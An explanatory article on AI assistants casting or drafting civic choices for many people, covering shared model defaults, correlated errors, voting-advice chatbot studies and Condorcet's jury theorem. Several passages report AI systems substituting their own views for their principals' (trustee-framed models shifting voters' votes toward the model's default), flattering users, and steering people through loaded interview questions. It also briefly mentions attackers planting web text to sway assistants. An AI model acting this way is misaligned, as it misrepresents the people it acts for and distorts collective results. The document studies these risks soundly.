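# AI assistants that act for many people at once in civic and collective choices

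## What does it mean for one AI assistant to act for many people?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which a company has trained on very large amounts of text, and most current assistants can also search the web and operate other software. Millions of people use them to draft letters, compare products and understand official forms. People can now also use them to take actions that somebody will later count, such as commenting on a planning proposal, signing a petition, voting in a company or a club, donating money or making a purchase.

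Whoever counts these acts usually treats each one as one person's choice. Ten thousand comments in favour of a new tram line suggest that ten thousand people each thought about trams, or at least cared enough to write. If the same assistant wrote or sent most of the comments, some of the agreement may have come from the assistant. This is not fraud, because the people are real and have every right to take part. But the count is a less reliable measure of how many people reached that view on their own, and the company behind the assistant may have an influence on the result that nobody gave it.

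### Principals, providers and defaults

An assistant's *principal* is the person it acts for. Lawyers and economists use the term for anyone who has an agent working on their behalf. The *provider* is the company that trains or runs the assistant and can change how it behaves for all its users. *Delegation* means that a principal lets an assistant make or carry out a choice for them. *Aggregation* is any procedure that turns many individual choices into one result. Examples include elections, tallies of public comments, and markets, where separate purchases add up to the demand that sellers respond to.

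Taking advice from an assistant is different from delegating a decision to it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. ChatGPT listed the races, compared candidates on issues Johnson raised, and replied at one point that it shouldn't tell him how to vote. Johnson still made the decision. The difference is less clear in practice, since someone who follows every suggestion has handed over the decision.

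A provider trains one model and runs many copies of it at the same time to serve different customers. The copy working for one resident receives the provider's standing instructions, the resident's request, any records the assistant keeps about them, and perhaps some web pages. It normally receives nothing from a neighbour's conversation. But the same model tends to produce similar outputs from similar inputs, so the copies' choices can line up without any communication or common plan. Their outputs can still differ, because models usually pick their words partly at random and the people they act for supply different information.

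Principals often give an assistant hardly any information about themselves. The *model default* is the answer a model gives when it has little or no information about the person it is acting for. This answer can come from the training text, later training on people's ratings, or a line in the provider's instructions, without anyone having chosen it on purpose. A default can also be to ask the principal or to do nothing.

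### A city with two street designs

In a hypothetical city, 1,000,000 voters have to choose between two designs for the main streets. Design A keeps the kerbside parking, and design B replaces it with cycle lanes. 400,000 voters use the same assistant and let it choose for them. The other 600,000 decide on their own, with 300,000 choosing each design.

The city is imaginary, which makes the arithmetic easy, and its rules are unusual. Public elections generally require people to vote themselves. Britain and France let some absent voters appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be another person. Even enthusiasts treat voting by AI proxy as distant. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, introduces the idea with the words "far more speculatively". Real delegation happens where the rules are looser, in public comments, petitions,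 online organisations and markets, and in company votes, where shareholders have long voted through representatives.

Suppose the assistant casts 400,000 votes, 300,000 for A and 100,000 for B. Delegated choices can agree like this for three reasons, and the tally alone does not show which applied.

The people an assistant acts for may already agree. If 300,000 of them want to keep the parking, and the assistant carries out every wish correctly, the tally is accurate and the assistant has added only convenience.

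A shared default can produce the same figures. Suppose the principals are actually split 200,000 to 200,000, and half of each camp has told the assistant enough about streets for it to vote as they would. That gives each design 100,000 votes. The assistant has no such information about the other 200,000 principals, and its default is A, so the delegated total is 300,000 to 100,000. Across the whole city, A wins by 600,000 to 400,000, although the voters are evenly split. Half of the default votes match what the principal wanted. The other 100,000 are wrong, and they don't cancel out because they all go to A. If the assistant had abstained for everyone it had no information about, the count would have been a tie at 400,000 each.

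Finally, someone could change or manipulate the model for everybody. The provider might issue an update that inadvertently gives more weight to traffic speed. A parking company might pay for favourable treatment, or an attacker might plant text on web pages that the assistant reads. If the change switches one delegated vote in twenty from B to A, 20,000 votes switch and the gap between the designs moves by 40,000, even though none of those principals has changed their mind.

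Only the shared default and the central change are new. People have always agreed with one another, often because they read the same newspaper or live with the same traffic. An editorial or a party's list of recommended votes also reaches many people from a single source, but readers can see who is recommending what, and each still has to act on it. People who delegate to an assistant may no longer see who is recommending what or have to act themselves. The resulting choices are *correlated*, meaning they agree more often than they would if each person had chosen separately, because they share a cause.

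Outsiders can find it hard to tell an accidental default from a deliberate change. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University whom NPR interviewed, pointed out that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose their sources. OpenAI referred NPR to a page where it states that it monitors its models for political bias. Batista also worried about flattery, where an assistant picks out whatever supports the way a user already leans. Flattery is a real fault, but it would tend to make supporters of A and B surer of their own choices, whereas a default pulls both groups the same way.

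How much an assistant relies on defaults depends on when it asks people for their views. In AI Frontiers' proposed design, a proxy looks at a person's voting history and past conversations, acts without consulting them if their position seems clear, and asks them questions if it doesn't. It can also guess an answer and check it with the person to learn how often it should ask. This seems sensible for someone whose records don't show the view they hold, but it helps less when someone has no view yet. The same essay concedes that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for a machine to find. Many residents will never have thought about kerbside parking, so they may have no preference for the assistant to represent.

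### What the person agreed to

Whether a choice was correlated is a separate matter from whether the person consented to it. Consent comes in four degrees.

At the lowest level, someone uses a person's name without their knowledge. A campaign does this when it copies names from a mailing list onto a petition, whether a human or a machine writes the text. This is not delegation, because the person never asked anyone to act for them.

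The next case is a one-time general authorisation. A resident tells the assistant in January to deal with city consultations, and in June it files a comment on a street plan that the resident has never heard of. Similar arrangements existed before AI assistants. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) mentions claims management companies, which submit template claims in bulk, for instance for delayed flights, and take a cut of the payout. Their customers nearly all want the same thing, so a company can fill in the gaps without much risk of misrepresenting them. Residents want different things from a street design, so an assistant that fills in the gaps is more likely to misrepresent them.

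A person can instead approve each act. For example, the assistant drafts a comment, and the resident reviews it and presses send. How much each approval means depends on how carefully the resident reads the draft. Someone who approves forty drafts without opening them has given something close to a general authorisation, though the record will show forty separate approvals.

A resident contributes most when they decide what to argue and write it in their own words, and the assistant corrects the spelling, shortens the text or translates it. Many such comments may end up with similar wording, but the opinions remain the residents' own.

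So far, people seem to use AI assistants mostly to draft text, and few seem to have given one standing authority to comment or vote on their behalf. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in requests to a government service. In almost all of them, a language model produced text and people did the rest by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of assistants navigating government websites on their own. However, they only collected cases that someone had already noticed and attributed to AI, so their study can't measure how common each kind of use is and could easily miss delegation that drew no attention.

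Delegation is easy to confuse with two older practices, fake accounts and paid letter campaigns. With fake accounts, one operator invents many people, and the accounts should be removed from the count because they don't represent anyone real. A paid letter campaign uses real people, who may well agree with what they send, but the organiser picks the side, supplies the words and pays for the sending. In delegation, the principal starts the process, and the assistant is not supposed to have a side of its own. Some cases fall in between. If a lobby group gave its members an assistant preloaded with the group's position, the result would be closer to a letter campaign, even if every member had signed up willingly.

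Even if all 400,000 principals in the city had validly authorised the assistant, the default could still have decided the street design.

### How many people, and how few companies

Google's figures give the best sense of scale. The usage study in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models over two weeks in April 2026. Citing that study, Schmitz and colleagues report that about 1% of Gemini requests involve dealings with government. Even so, Iscenko and colleagues calculate that government services and civic obligations take up almost twenty times as large a share of AI use as of people's time. According to Armstrong (2026), in *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, licences, fines, fees and taxes account for 40.1% of Gemini's government and civic use. Civic obligations and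 participation, including questions about jury duty and voting procedures, account for 26%. Together, the two sources suggest that about one Gemini request in four hundred concerns civic obligations or participation, and only some of those would involve expressing an opinion.

Voting information is a minority use as well. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Pew Research Center survey in mid-October asked only about current use and found that 8% used AI chatbots for election information of any kind (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Two in five of that 8%, or roughly 3% of adults, wanted suggestions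 on how to choose a candidate, according to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

There are good reasons to want these numbers to grow. Dealing with government takes time, effort and patience, and Schmitz and colleagues argue that assistants can reduce all three by explaining rules, filling in forms and chasing replies. They cite a study in which Boston made contact easier with an app for municipal requests, which led to 33% more reports. Nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government consultations in Google's data took place outside office hours. AI Frontiers adds that poorer groups often vote less, and that equal access to a proxy would be fairer because it would bring their say closer to everyone else's.

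Access to AI assistants is not equal now. Iscenko and colleagues find that the 20% of countries with the lowest adoption produce only 2% of AI conversations. In Pew's October survey, 11% of Americans under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. The 400,000 people in the imaginary city would probably not be representative of its population.

They would, however, quite plausibly share a provider. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 49% used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT. So about nine in ten American chatbot users used one company's product, though some may have used others too. Google counted more than 900 million monthly users of the Gemini app in May 2026 and more than a billion of AI Mode, its AI search service. Counting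 brands can also understate the concentration, since apps with different names may run on the same company's model. An assistant that reaches 40% of a city's voters would therefore have close to the reach ChatGPT already has among American adults, though it is still hypothetical that all of those voters would let it choose.

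## How alike are the choices an assistant makes for different people?

The less an assistant knows about the person it acts for, the more its choices depend on the model's defaults, and some defaults strongly favor one answer. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), language models voted on 47 proposals without being given a politician to imitate. Two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen-72B, voted for all but four. An assistant running on either model would probably vote for almost any proposal on behalf of someone who had told it nothing.

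### Right about most people and wrong about the total

Suppose voters are evenly split between A and B, and their assistants vote as they would 85% of the time. If the errors fall evenly, 15% of each side's supporters get the wrong vote, the errors cancel, and the total stays 50–50. If A is the default and every error goes towards it, the assistants are still wrong 15% of the time, but the total becomes 65–35. All the errors then fall on B's supporters, 30% of whom have their votes cast for A.

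In general, let p be A's true share, and let a and b be the error rates among supporters of A and of B. The share of all votes that are wrong is pa + (1 − p)b, while the error in A's share of the total is (1 − p)b − pa. Accuracy per person therefore depends on the sum of these two kinds of error, and the error in the total depends on the difference between them. An accuracy figure like 85% limits how far off the total can be, but it doesn't show whether the total is right. In the imaginary city with two street designs, the assistant voted as its principals wanted in 75% of cases, and an even split still came out as 300,000 to 100,000.

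A default can distort the total even when it is the best guess for each person. Suppose 60% of the people an assistant represents prefer A, and the assistant knows nothing else about them. Choosing A for everyone gets 60% of the votes right, which no other rule can beat, but it makes the result unanimous. If the assistant drew each vote at random, with a 60% chance of A, it would be right only 52% of the time, but the total would be about 60–40. So a provider that tunes an assistant to be right about each person as often as possible may make the total less accurate.

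### Defaults in voting advice

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash which party each of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election should vote for. They gave it each person's survey answers about taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, including how much each issue mattered to them, but no information about age, class or party loyalty. Their benchmark was a formula of the kind voting advice websites use. It multiplies the distance between voter and party on each issue by the issue's importance to the voter, adds up the results, and picks the party with the smallest total.

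Gemini agreed with the benchmark for just under 70% of voters, and its disagreements changed the parties' overall shares. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, compared with about 19% under the benchmark, and the left-wing Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the benchmark matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, so when Gemini chose a different party, it was usually on the same side of politics.

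Just over half of these voters would still have ended up with a party closer to their stated views than the one they had chosen, about a third would have voted the same way, and around 12% would have ended up further away. People with little interest in politics or little formal education gained the most. The same advice could therefore improve most people's choices and tilt the national result. It is unclear how much of this tilt would appear in ordinary use, because real users rarely state their views as numbers on three scales, and Gemini handled the voters in batches of 20, which may have affected its answers. The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of what people want, since only about 15% of the sample had voted for the AfD.

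Before the Netherlands' general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting guides and found a cruder pattern. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported a split of 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that the centre-right CDA hardly ever appeared, even when the user's answers matched its positions exactly. Because the two favoured parties are on opposite sides, someone who compared only the left and right totals might see little wrong, even though the parties in between lost most of their support in the chatbots' advice.

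Assistants from different companies can also make the same choice. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment in the last week before Japan's February 2026 election, in which five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voter profiles with left-leaning views. The researchers traced this to the sources the models could access. If so, the bias came largely from which web sources were open to AI systems, and a voter who switched to another company's assistant would have received much the same advice.

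Ordinary chatbots often decline to name a party. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) covers a study that found this in Spain, where Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 Americans put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts just before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Results are less consistent across products. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates in the same campaign, and Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually gave an answer when pressed. Declining does little harm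 to the overall result, but an assistant assigned to cast a vote can't always decline.

### What the assistant knows about the person

The obvious remedy is better *elicitation*, meaning the questions and records by which an assistant learns what its user wants. HABERMOLT, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users, offers some evidence on how well this works (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). An agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a free-text memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion in the user's name without consulting them. It can also propose a statement for the group to adopt. Every agent then ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs, picks the winner. Users can also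 send their agent to a particular debate, in which case it interviews them about that topic before writing anything. They can edit the results afterwards, though few do.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the texts' content. Higher scores mean more similar texts, and the maximum is 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user.

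Opinions from agents with longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more like the others in their debate (a rank correlation of +0.15). Outside agents, which users ran themselves and which presumably used a wider range of models, did not produce more varied opinions either, scoring 0.747. Low and colleagues think that the opinions may reflect the models' own views of a topic instead of the users', and that this happens with language models in general, not just one.

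The comparison with interviews is suggestive, but it rests on only 33 interview-based opinions, against 766 written from memory. People chose whether to be interviewed, and those who did may have had more unusual views or picked more divisive topics. The study also has no score for opinions that users wrote themselves, so we can't tell how much of the 0.745 score reflects real agreement. Two texts that open the same way can also disagree later on.

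An agent that interviews people about their views can also sway them through its choice of questions. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a debate about banning social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards a ban if their agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A human interviewer who habitually asked one of these questions would sway a few dozen people, but if one model interviews everyone, the same habit could sway them all in the same direction.

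Research on "digital twins", which are models set up to answer questions as particular individuals would, also suggests that detailed personal data can add surprisingly little accuracy. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with rich data about each person scored 0.748 for accuracy, twins with only demographic facts such as age and sex scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Twins can look better than this when their accuracy is given as a percentage of the human ceiling. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a set of twins that reached 0.717, or 87.7% of that ceiling. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that the ceiling is how consistently people repeat their own answers when asked again, which is about 0.82 here. It is fair to adjust for people's inconsistency, but those twins' answers varied much less than the people's did. In a follow-up with new questions, the twins'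 answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (about 0.20) and drifted towards the population average.

*Training AI to Govern for Us*, an essay by the teachers of a Stanford class, describes a similar experiment with votes. First, 30 students voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would be used as a test. Each student then spent a session teaching an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 how they think about such votes. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin flips. The essay doesn't report which way the errors went. If voters were evenly split, agents with 62% accuracy could vote anywhere from 50–50, if their errors cancelled out, to 88–12, if all the errors went the same way.

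Two agents matched all ten votes. One student had noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten quick questions that she would find hard. The other had his agent argue with his answers. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, two or more of the 30 would get perfect scores about 3% of the time. The students' methods may therefore well have helped, but there were only two of them. The teachers also noticed that they weren't sure what they thought on many issues, and that it sometimes felt as if Claude was doing the thinking for them.

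In some studies, personalisation has preserved differences between people. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from 267 volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They retrained several models on data from half of the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The better models were right 69% to 77% of the time. They were more accurate than assuming that everyone on the left wants all of Lula's policies and everyone on the right wants all of Bolsonaro's, so they had picked up differences within each camp. Combining the predictions with a small sample of real answers also estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone.

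Retraining probably explains much of this, because it moves the model's default closer to the group's. Ordinary assistants are not retrained in this way on the people whose votes they might cast. All the models also predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than non-graduates. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) makes the more general point that a better estimate of the total can come with unequal accuracy for different citizens.

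The Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made its answers to Democrats and Republicans slightly less alike. Each participant asked the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two other AI models rated how far each answer favoured either party. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The results are preliminary, and they can't show whether the assistant was representing its users better or flattering them.

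### Doing what people want or what is good for them

How much the default matters also depends on what the assistant is trying to do. Political theorists distinguish between a *delegate*, who does what the people they represent would do, and a *trustee*, who does what they judge best for those people. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave language models each of these roles. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models then voted on behalf of each voter on ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage, and five policies on which experts largely agree.

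As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no. In one version, it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores, with more or less weight on the later periods, and the option with the higher total got the vote. They also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without reference to any voter, and used this as the model default.

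On the contested policies, trustee votes that gave heavy weight to the long term were closer to the model's default than delegate votes were. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a trustee, while GPT-4o's match rose from 63% to 83%. Across the four models, average support for increasing immigration into the United States rose from 59% to 92%, although the voters were the same. There were exceptions, such as the minimum wage, on which Claude Sonnet moved slightly away from its default.

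The shift fell mainly on voters who disagreed with the models' default. Agreement with the default rose from 19% to nearly 62% among Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% among Democratic ones. This is the same one-sided error as in the 85% example, though a trustee may not regard it as an error. On the policies where experts agree, the shift looks like an improvement. Average support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Someone who wants their assistant to take account of evidence they haven't read might welcome that result but object to what the same instruction did on immigration.

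These voters never existed, so nobody can check whether the delegate votes were accurate or whether real people would have accepted the trustee's judgement. Companies have also replaced the models since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The mechanism seems more likely to persist, because asking a model what is good for a person invites it to use its own view of what is good. A provider could cause such a shift with a few words in the assistant's standing instructions, and users might notice only that the assistant had become more thoughtful.

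### Copies of one model and models from rival companies

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often separate copies of a model agree when they aren't acting for anyone. The researchers gave 301 people and 16 language models 12 open requests, such as naming a colour or a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner, or for differing from one. The models' reward was only described in their instructions. The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen answers are the same.

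| Task | Two people | Two copies of the same model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Differing matters when identical choices would conflict, for instance if everybody's assistant books the same quiet hour at the town hall. The models understood the task well enough, and their written reasoning in the third condition was mostly about finding obscure answers. But copies of one model apparently tend to think of the same ones.

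Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make the copies less alike. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, reduced agreement in all three tasks, though people still differed more often even at the highest setting. The researchers also gave copies *personas*, each with the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of the human participants. This brought the copies' answers closer to the human pattern, but they still differed less often than people's did. Pairing different models helped more, as the table shows. So did having the models first list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, which cut agreement between copies to 12%. Picking at random is useful for booking an hour at the town hall, but it doesn't help someone who wants an assistant to vote for their actual preference.

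Naming a colour is very different from voting, and the answers date from November 2025. The models also varied widely. When they were trying to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 93% of the time. Even so, the first row of the table probably shows roughly what happens when many people give the same assistant a task and no information about themselves.

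The drop from 58% to 36% suggests that a city whose residents use several companies' models would get more varied choices. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about creative work. It fits a statistical model to data on people creating things with AI agents and uses it to predict what would happen as more people adopted them. The model predicts that with a single agent whose output varies little, the collective work becomes less diverse as use spreads. With a varied mix of agents, the work stays about as diverse as before, even when the agents strongly influence each piece.

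However, models with different names may still be similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their mistakes had been random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. People who switch to one of the best assistants may therefore get similar mistakes whichever company they choose.

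Forecasting studies report high correlations too. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, which made ten such agents equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.74 to 0.82, across 568 questions whose outcomes are now known. This last figure is less striking than it looks, because even forecasters working independently would have correlated errors on this measure when a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

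*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) extends this objection to the whole field. It argues that judging whether models agree *too much* requires deciding how much independent models would agree, and that the answer also depends on which models and questions a researcher picks. Two models that both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones will often agree, even if they haven't influenced each other or shared a source. Delegated choices do have a natural baseline, which is how often the principals would have agreed if they had chosen for themselves. The Stanford class and the Brazilian study collected the real choices needed to calculate it. HABERMOLT did not, and Fulay and colleagues used imaginary voters, who had no real choices to collect.

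## What does a majority show when many of its votes share one source?

How a shared assistant changes what a majority shows depends on what people are voting about. Some questions have a right answer that nobody knows for sure, such as which of the city's two street designs will cause fewer accidents. A majority on such a question is evidence about the answer, but weaker evidence if many of the votes came from one source. On other questions, people simply want different things. Most of the theory concerns questions of fact, so this section starts with them.

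### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known reason for trusting a majority on a question of fact is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same chance, greater than one half, of picking the correct one. It also assumes that the voters are *independent*, meaning that learning that one voter was right doesn't change the odds that another was. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, provided both have an odd number of voters so that ties can't occur. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches 100%.

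Suppose three voters are each right two times in three. All three are right with probability 8/27, and exactly two are right with probability 12/27, so the majority is right with probability 20/27, or 74%. Estlund (1994) notes in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that if each voter is right only 51% of the time, the majority has a 62% chance of being right with 250 voters and a 98% chance with 10,000. These calculations multiply the voters' separate probabilities, which is valid only if the voters are independent.

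Now suppose the city's 1,000,000 voters vote on which design will cause fewer accidents, and each is right 55% of the time. About 550,000 will vote correctly, and chance will typically move that number by only about 500, so the majority is almost certain to be right. Even with 1,001 such voters, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time.

Secret voting does not make votes independent in this sense. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* that secrecy stops one vote from influencing another, but both can still have a common cause. Jurors hear the same witness and sit in the same hot room. If the witness is lying, many of them will make the same mistake. Two residents who never meet but ask the same assistant about accidents are in a similar position.

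### The effective number of votes

The *effective number* of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much statistical information as the correlated ones. For n votes with an average correlation of r between pairs, it is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 means that two votes are unrelated, and 1 means that they always match. The formula comes from survey research. Variance is the usual measure of how much something varies by chance. For the average of n independent votes, it equals the variance of a single vote divided by n. A correlation of r between the votes multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because shared errors don't cancel out. The average is therefore only as precise as one taken from fewer independent votes.

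If the average correlation between voters is r = 0.01, a million votes estimate the average only about as precisely as 100 independent votes would. Such a small correlation would be hard to notice between any two voters, and a little copying is enough to produce it. If one voter in ten copies the same source and everyone else votes independently, about one pair in a hundred consists of two copiers, which gives an average correlation of about 0.01. Adding more voters with the same average correlation barely helps, because the effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1/r.

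Researchers have applied the formula to panels of AI "judges", models that grade text or answer questions and then vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With independent errors, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). The panel was more reliable when all nine agreed, with 90.9% of those answers correct, but independent errors would have raised that figure to 99.99%.

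Other panels give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, though the panel outperformed each of its members. *RoPoLL* (2026) finds correlations of 0.49 on two sets of questions and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, no number of judges could provide more than about 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes, respectively. Another model supplied the reference answers for the third set, which may explain some of the agreement.

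The effective number does not determine how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose two electorates, each of a million people, vote on 100 questions. In the first, 55.5% of voters are right on each of 99 questions, but only 5.5% are right on the other one. In the second, 59.5% are right on each of 55 questions, and 49.5% are right on each of the other 45. Both electorates have an average voter who is right 55% of the time and an average correlation of 0.01, so both have an effective number of about 100. But the majority is right on 99 questions in the first electorate and on only 55 in the second.

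Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains why this happens. Three voters can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers, each with an unknown probability. The voters' individual accuracies, their pairwise correlations, and the fact that probabilities add up to one give only seven equations for these eight unknowns. With more voters, the unknowns outnumber the equations by far more. Kaniovski also finds a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on the majority's chance of being right. To know the majority's chance of being right, we need to know how often large numbers of voters are wrong together.

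### Better voters and a worse majority

If 400,000 of the city's voters follow an assistant that is right about accidents 80% of the time, each of them becomes much more accurate, since they were right 55% of the time on their own. The other 600,000 still decide independently and are right 55% of the time.

| Correct votes | When the assistant is right | When the assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
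| 600,000 independent voters | 330,000 | 330,000 |
| 400,000 followers | 400,000 | 0 |
| Total | 730,000 | 330,000 |

The majority is now right exactly when the assistant is, which is 80% of the time. The average voter's accuracy has risen from 55% to 65%, but the city's risk of choosing the more dangerous design has risen from negligible to one in five.

It takes far fewer than 400,000 followers to do this. Let s be the share of voters who follow the assistant. When the assistant is wrong, the only correct votes come from the independent voters, and they make up (1 − s)p of the total. The majority survives the mistake only if (1 − s)p is greater than 1/2, which means that s must be less than:

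1 − 1/(2p)

If independent voters are right 55% of the time, the assistant's mistakes decide the result once about 9% of voters follow it. When 8% follow it and it is wrong, the independent voters still cast 506,000 correct votes out of a million, and the city gets the right answer. When 10% follow it, they cast only 495,000, and the city gets the wrong answer. This threshold is lower when people know less about the question. It is about 2% if independent voters are right 51% of the time, and 29% if they are right 70% of the time.

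The assistant's accuracy does not appear in the formula. A more accurate assistant makes a wrong result rarer, but it doesn't change how many followers it takes for a mistake to decide the vote. The size of the city doesn't appear either, which affects how earlier results on correlated votes apply. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion still holds if the average correlation between votes is small enough, and that the limit is lower for larger groups. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general version: a large electorate still finds the right answer if the average covariance between voters (a measure of how far their errors move together) shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

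Many ordinary influences probably meet this condition. People talk to their families and neighbours, and a city ten times larger has ten times as many families, so two given voters are less likely to belong to the same one. Pivato shows that the result also holds after people have discussed the question, provided that nobody is too influential. But an assistant that serves 40% of voters in a town, a city and a country is no less influential in the larger electorates.

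### Followers who sometimes disagree

In a 1989 model by Philip Boland and colleagues, each voter has some probability of copying the judgement of an opinion leader, such as a newspaper editor, and otherwise decides alone. Estlund argues that such copying doesn't necessarily break the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

Estlund agrees that complete deference breaks independence unless the leader is always right or always wrong, but partial deference does not always break it. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time and are right 60% of the time. Both voters are right in 36% of cases, which is 60% of 60%, so whether one is right is independent of whether the other is, even though the same leader influences both. Estlund also shows that this deference can make them more accurate than they would be alone.

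It works only if the voters "add some wisdom", in Estlund's phrase, by being better than chance at picking when to disagree. Suppose someone follows the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten, and the editorials are right 70% of the time. If the reader chooses at random which ones to reject, the reader will be right 58% of the time. Estlund's condition for independence requires the reader to be right 70% of the time, so the reader must be fairly good at spotting when the newspaper is wrong.

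If the two-voter example were extended to a city, the votes could not all be independent. Each voter in the example is right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right, but only 50% when the leader is wrong. Across a million such voters, the share of correct votes would therefore depend on whether the leader was right.

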